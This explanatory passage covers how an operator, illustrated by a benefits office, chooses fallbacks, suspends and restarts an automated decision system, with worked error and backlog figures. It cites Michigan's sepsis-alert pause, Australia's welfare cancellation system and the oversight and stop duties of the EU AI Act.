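Fixed rules are much faster. For example, the office could grant every application with a declared income below the limit for that household size. Suppose this rule gets 12% of cases wrong, or 120 a day. That is worse than the 70 errors a day under the modest fault, but better than the 150 when the tax link fails. The rule has to use declared income, because a rule that used the tax records would also receive the zeros from the failed link.

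Giving every applicant the same default outcome takes no work. About 600 of the 1,000 daily applicants qualify, so paying everyone means 400 wrong grants a day and paying no one means 600 wrong refusals. A wrong refusal counts five times as much as a wrong grant, so the harm scores are 400 and 3,000, compared with 150 on a normal day. Either default would therefore do more harm than the broken tax link, which scores 250 with its 100 extra wrong grants.

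The office can also hold applications until the system is repaired. Nobody gets a wrong decision, but 600 eligible people a day go without money for as long as the repair takes.

The choice of fallback also affects which outcomes the model later learns from. This matters most to operators such as lenders, who see outcomes only for applications they approve.

| Fallback | Who bears most of the harm | Effect on the outcome data |
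|---|---|---|
| Staff | Applicants in the queue | The first outcomes come from whichever cases staff chose to decide first |
| Fixed rules | People with unusual circumstances, such as the self-employed | A lender learns nothing about people the rule refuses |
| Approving everyone | Taxpayers or the lender, and people who later have to repay | A lender learns about people it would normally refuse |
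| Refusing everyone | Eligible applicants | A lender learns nothing |
| Waiting | Eligible applicants without savings | No outcomes until decisions resume, and none for people who give up |

In a hospital, switching a model off changes patients' treatment and therefore their records. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports on a simulation with intensive-care data in which using predictive models could impair their later performance and that of other models. Records from a suspension show what happens without the model's warnings, so training the next version on a mix of these and other records could skew it. The record of which version made each decision should also cover the fallback, so that the operator can separate the two periods before retraining.

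### How fast a backlog grows

The office's usual staff can decide 200 applications a day. Suppose it borrows enough people to decide 500 of the 1,000 that arrive each day. The other 500 join the queue, which reaches 5,000 after ten days. If the system then resumes deciding all new applications, the enlarged staff need ten more days to clear the queue. With only the usual staff, the queue would reach 8,000 and take 40 days to clear.

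The repaired system could decide all 5,000 queued cases in minutes, but if the tax link were still faulty, those decisions would include about 500 extra errors.

Total waiting time grows faster than the length of the suspension. If staff take applications in order of arrival, the 10,000 people who apply during a ten-day suspension wait five days on average, or 50,000 days in total. In a 20-day suspension, twice as many people wait twice as long, so the total is 200,000 days. The earlier estimate of the harm from a false halt left this out, because it counted each application in the queue as a twentieth of a wrong decision however long it waited. If the office instead counts 200 days of waiting as one wrong decision, the ten-day suspension still equals 250 wrong decisions. A five-day suspension equals 63, and a 20-day one equals 1,000.

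For longer suspensions, the office can combine two fallbacks. Fixed rules could decide the 500 simplest applications each day while staff decide the other 500, so no queue forms. If the rules are wrong on 6% of the simple cases and staff on 7% of the harder ones, the office makes 30 + 35 = 65 errors a day, 15 more than with a healthy model. Using staff alone adds 25 a day over a ten-day suspension, and is better only if the suspension lasts less than about six days.

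### The pause of Michigan's sepsis alerts

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, the University of Michigan's hospital suspended alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model because the nurses and doctors, who were the model's fallback, could not keep up with them. Nurses were complaining of too many alerts. The model estimates each patient's risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within the next six hours. The hospital had set it to alert staff when the score reached 6 out of 100.

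In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later counted the alerts at Michigan and 23 other hospitals. They compared the week starting three weeks before each hospital's first COVID-19 case with the week starting three weeks after it.

| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
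| Alerts a day | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | |

Part of the rise in the share was harmless, because the hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average. But having fewer healthy patients can't increase the number of alerts. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered one, the share would have risen only to 953 / 6,634 = 14%. Either the new patients were at greater risk of sepsis, or the model was mistaking COVID-19 for it.

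The people involved described the cause differently. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) called the alerts spurious and wrote that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. One of them chaired the hospital committee that switched the model off. Wong and colleagues, including Karandeep Singh, who also co-wrote that paper, did not measure the model's accuracy and left open whether the alerts were right. They noted that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short. Singh said in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even well-resourced hospitals have limited capacity to respond.

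The study also did not measure whether the pause helped patients. The hospital may have lost little by pausing. According to NHLBI, the US government's heart and lung research institute, an earlier study at Michigan found that the model missed 67% of 2,552 hospital stays with sepsis in 2018 and 2019. At that rate, the pause removed warnings for at most about a third of sepsis cases, and doctors would have noticed some of those by themselves.

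The hospital was already running a fixed version of this model, so a freeze would have changed nothing. Michigan paused the alerts because of nurses' reports and had no preset threshold, although the figures suggest that one might have triggered a pause sooner. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert had been 9% or 10% in every week before the pandemic. It was 11% in the second week after the first case and 15% in the third, and Michigan paused the alerts in the fourth. The total number of alerts stayed within its earlier range until the third week, because falling patient numbers offset the rising share.

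### Matching the response to the cause

If the office knows what went wrong, it can usually choose between freezing and suspending without any calculation.

| Cause | Effect of freezing | Effect of suspending |
|---|---|---|
| Bad update | Restores normal accuracy if the approved version is sound | Unnecessary unless no sound version exists |
| Corrupted input | Stops the model learning from the bad data, but the errors continue | Prevents the errors if the fallback uses other data |
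| Drift | Stops the model adapting, so it often does harm | Helps only if the live model has become worse than the fallback |
| Fault in shared software | None | Prevents the errors if the fallback doesn't use that software |

Drift needs the most care because the right response depends on what changed. In a month with many self-employed applicants, neither freezing nor suspending would help, because staff would also find these cases hard and the model needs the outcomes of these cases in order to improve. After a sudden change in the law, suspending works better than freezing, because every stored version applies the old rule while staff can learn the new one in a day. Australia's payment cancellations were a case of this kind, and returning to an older version of the software would not have helped. AAP's *System that cancelled welfare payments taken offline* reports that the system unlawfully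 cancelled the payments of 964 job seekers between April 2022 and July 2024, and that many had to produce detailed old documents to get their money back.

The fallback can also have the same fault as the automated system. If the software that sends out decisions is mixing up applicants' names, staff who enter their decisions in that software will send them to the wrong people too. Before it needs a fallback, the office should list the databases and programs that each one depends on.

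### When the cause is unknown

Often the office will know that errors have risen without knowing why. Freezing then works only if the last approved version doesn't share the fault. Let q be the probability that it does, H the number of extra errors a day that it would then make, and C the extra daily cost of the fallback, also measured in wrong decisions. A freeze is expected to cost q × H a day and a suspension costs C, so the office should suspend when

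q × H > C, or q > C / H

For the modest fault, H is 20. If rules and staff share the work, C is 15, so the office should suspend only if it is more than 75% sure (15 / 20) that the approved version has the same fault. The table gives the break-even probability for larger faults and other fallbacks. "Never" means C is greater than H.

| Extra errors a day if the fault is shared | Rules and staff (C = 15) | Staff alone for ten days (C = 25) | Fixed rules alone (C = 70) |
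|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | Never | Never |
| 50 | 30% | 50% | Never |
| 100 | 15% | 25% | 70% |

A severe fault therefore justifies suspension even on fairly weak suspicion, while a mild one hardly ever does. The formula leaves out the one or two extra errors a day that a healthy frozen model makes because it isn't updated. Counting them would lower the break-even probability slightly. The formula also assumes that the harm is similar from day to day. If a single day's decisions could kill someone or cause irreversible losses, the office should include that harm in H, and the break-even probability may fall close to zero.

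The table also leaves out the value of the staff's time. If each person decides 25 applications a day, 500 applications need 20 people. The office has valued a working day at four wrong decisions, so taking these people from other work adds the equivalent of 80 wrong decisions a day. Counting both the rules and the staff, C rises from 15 to 95, and suspending the whole system is barely worthwhile even for a severe fault that the office knows is shared.

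The office can often estimate q from evidence it already has. If it has been running a frozen copy beside the live model, it can compare their errors as soon as CUSUM raises the alarm. In the about 3,400 outcomes before the alarm for the modest fault, the live model will have made about 238 errors. The copy will have made about the same number if it shares the fault and about 170 if it is sound, a gap that chance alone is very unlikely to produce. The rule matters most when a faster metric sets off the alarm before any outcomes arrive, or when the office has no copy to compare.

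### Suspending part of the system

A partial suspension sends only some decisions to the fallback. When the link to the tax agency fails for a quarter of the people with earnings, it affects 200 applicants a day, the most the usual staff can decide. If the system marks the records it failed to retrieve, the office can send those 200 to staff and leave the other 800 to the model, and no queue forms. Even if one person's working day is counted as equal to four wrong decisions, the eight people needed cost the equivalent of 32 wrong decisions and prevent 100.

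This works only if the system can identify which cases are affected. If it has already replaced the missing values with zeros, the office has to send the case of everyone with no recorded earnings to staff. That is 400 people a day, so the office would need to borrow staff or accept a queue.

The office could instead divide the work by outcome, letting the system grant applications while staff review the 400 it would refuse. This protects applicants from the error the office considers worst, but it doesn't prevent the wrong grants caused by the broken tax link.

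After a bad update, the office can also let the system decide the applications on which the live model and the frozen copy agree, and have staff decide the rest. In the earlier example, the live model made 70 errors a day and the copy made 50. Both were wrong on 40 applications, and they disagreed on another 40. The system would therefore make 40 errors on the 960 applications it decided, and staff would decide the other 40. Disputed cases are probably harder than average, but staff would have to get more than 10 of them wrong before an ordinary freeze, with its 50 errors, was better.

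A partial suspension can also miss decisions that should be suspended. After its first pause, Australia's employment department, DEWR, paused further elements because the system was not following the law or was not rigorous enough. ACOSS, an Australian welfare organisation, objected that most cancellations were on hold but temporary payment stops continued under the same system, affecting hundreds of thousands of people each quarter. It wanted the government to stop all penalties. An operator that keeps part of a faulty system running should therefore check samples from that part too, because it may have the same fault.

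### Moving from a freeze to a suspension

Freezing first and suspending later is often sensible, because a freeze disrupts little while staff look for the cause. Suppose an unexplained fault adds 100 errors a day, and the office estimates from past incidents that there is a 20% chance the approved version has the same fault. If staff are the only fallback and the cost of their time is ignored, suspending is better only when that chance is above 25%, so the office freezes.

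The next day, staff fully check 20 of the frozen version's decisions. Its error rate is 5% if it is sound and 15% if it shares the fault. Three errors in 20 are about four times as likely at the higher rate, so finding three raises the probability that the version shares the fault from 20% to about 50%, and the office should suspend. Finding one error lowers that probability to about 8%, and the freeze can continue. For the modest fault, checking 20 cases would provide almost no evidence, but the office also loses less by waiting.

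A frozen version also falls further behind an updated model as it ages. In the earlier example, the gap passes 15 errors a day after about six and a half weeks. If the office still can't retrain safely by then, combining rules and staff becomes the better choice.

The office should write these limits down beforehand, along with the names of the people who may act on them. Stopping should be easier than restarting, so any trained member of the oversight team could be allowed to turn a freeze into a suspension, while lifting a halt could require two people, at least one of whom isn't responsible for the queue. A manager with 5,000 applications waiting has a strong incentive to believe the alarm was false. With the threshold chosen by cost, about nine in ten halts should be responses to real problems, so a manager who overrides a halt without new evidence will usually be wrong.

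Someone still has to be able to override a halt, since some halts will be false alarms. The office could require a written reason for each override and let it expire after a day unless somebody renews it. These records would also show how often the overrides were right.

### Duties to stop under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these powers and duties compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for benefits. The European Commission publishes the text as amended in July 2026.

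*Article 14* requires the company or agency that provides such a system to design it so that people can oversee it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to disregard or reverse its output and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The article doesn't define a safe state for each use, but if the benefits office's system refused every applicant after someone pressed the button, that would be unlikely to count as safe.

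Under *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to consider that its system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. Restoring a sound version could count as a correction, so the article seems to allow a freeze.

*Article 26* contains the duty to suspend. It requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to monitor it. If they have reason to consider that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. The article does not mention returning to an earlier version. If the benefits office had built its own system, it would be both provider and deployer, and would have to work out whether a freeze ended the risk or it had to stop using the system.

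None of the three articles requires an automatic brake or sets a threshold. An alarm with few false positives would arguably give a deployer "reason to consider" that there is a risk, so an office that installs a brake may find it harder to justify keeping the system running after the brake is triggered. Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which rules out a duty officer who needs permission to stop the system. Financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

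These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the three articles without changing them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use on those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

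### Returning in stages

A suspension gives the office a good way to test the repaired system. After ten days, staff have decided 5,000 applications, and the office can run the new version on all of them in an afternoon. Suppose staff are wrong on 5% of cases and their mistakes are independent of the model's. A version that is back to a 5% error rate would then disagree with staff on about 475 applications, and one that still errs on 7% would disagree on about 565. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. The test is fair only if staff took applications in order of arrival, because a set of easy cases would make the new version look more accurate than it is.

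Finlayson and colleagues recommend that a hospital introducing a model in a new setting first run it without showing clinicians its output. After suspending a model, an operator can test it the same way while the fallback is still making the decisions, so the test doesn't prolong the suspension.

Next, the office can return new applications to the system in stages. With staff deciding 500 a day, the queue shrinks only when the system decides more than half of the new applications. If the system decides 20% of them for three days, 50% for the next three and all of them after that, the queue grows from 5,000 to 5,900 and takes about 18 days to clear from the start of the return, instead of ten. The slower return lets staff catch a failed repair while it affects only 200 people a day. During the first stage, staff should draw all 20 daily checks from the system's own decisions, so that three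 days are enough to reveal a severe fault.

Australia is restarting its system in stages, by type of decision. DEWR's *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, from August 2026, set out stages running through 2026 and early 2027. Each paused provision would resume only once the head of the department was satisfied that the decision processes and software would work as intended and lawfully. The department has also been testing and documenting every decision process that could affect a payment. Two elements resumed on 26 October 2026. One of them, on hold for 25 months, cancels payments to people who do not meet a requirement to reconnect with the service within four weeks.

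The benefits office could not keep its fallback running for nearly that long. It can still restore the least harmful decisions first, for example by letting the system grant applications again while staff continue to review refusals. Because of the label delay, the brake on confirmed errors can't detect a failed repair in the first 14 days after the system returns, so the office has to keep its borrowed staff on call for at least that long.
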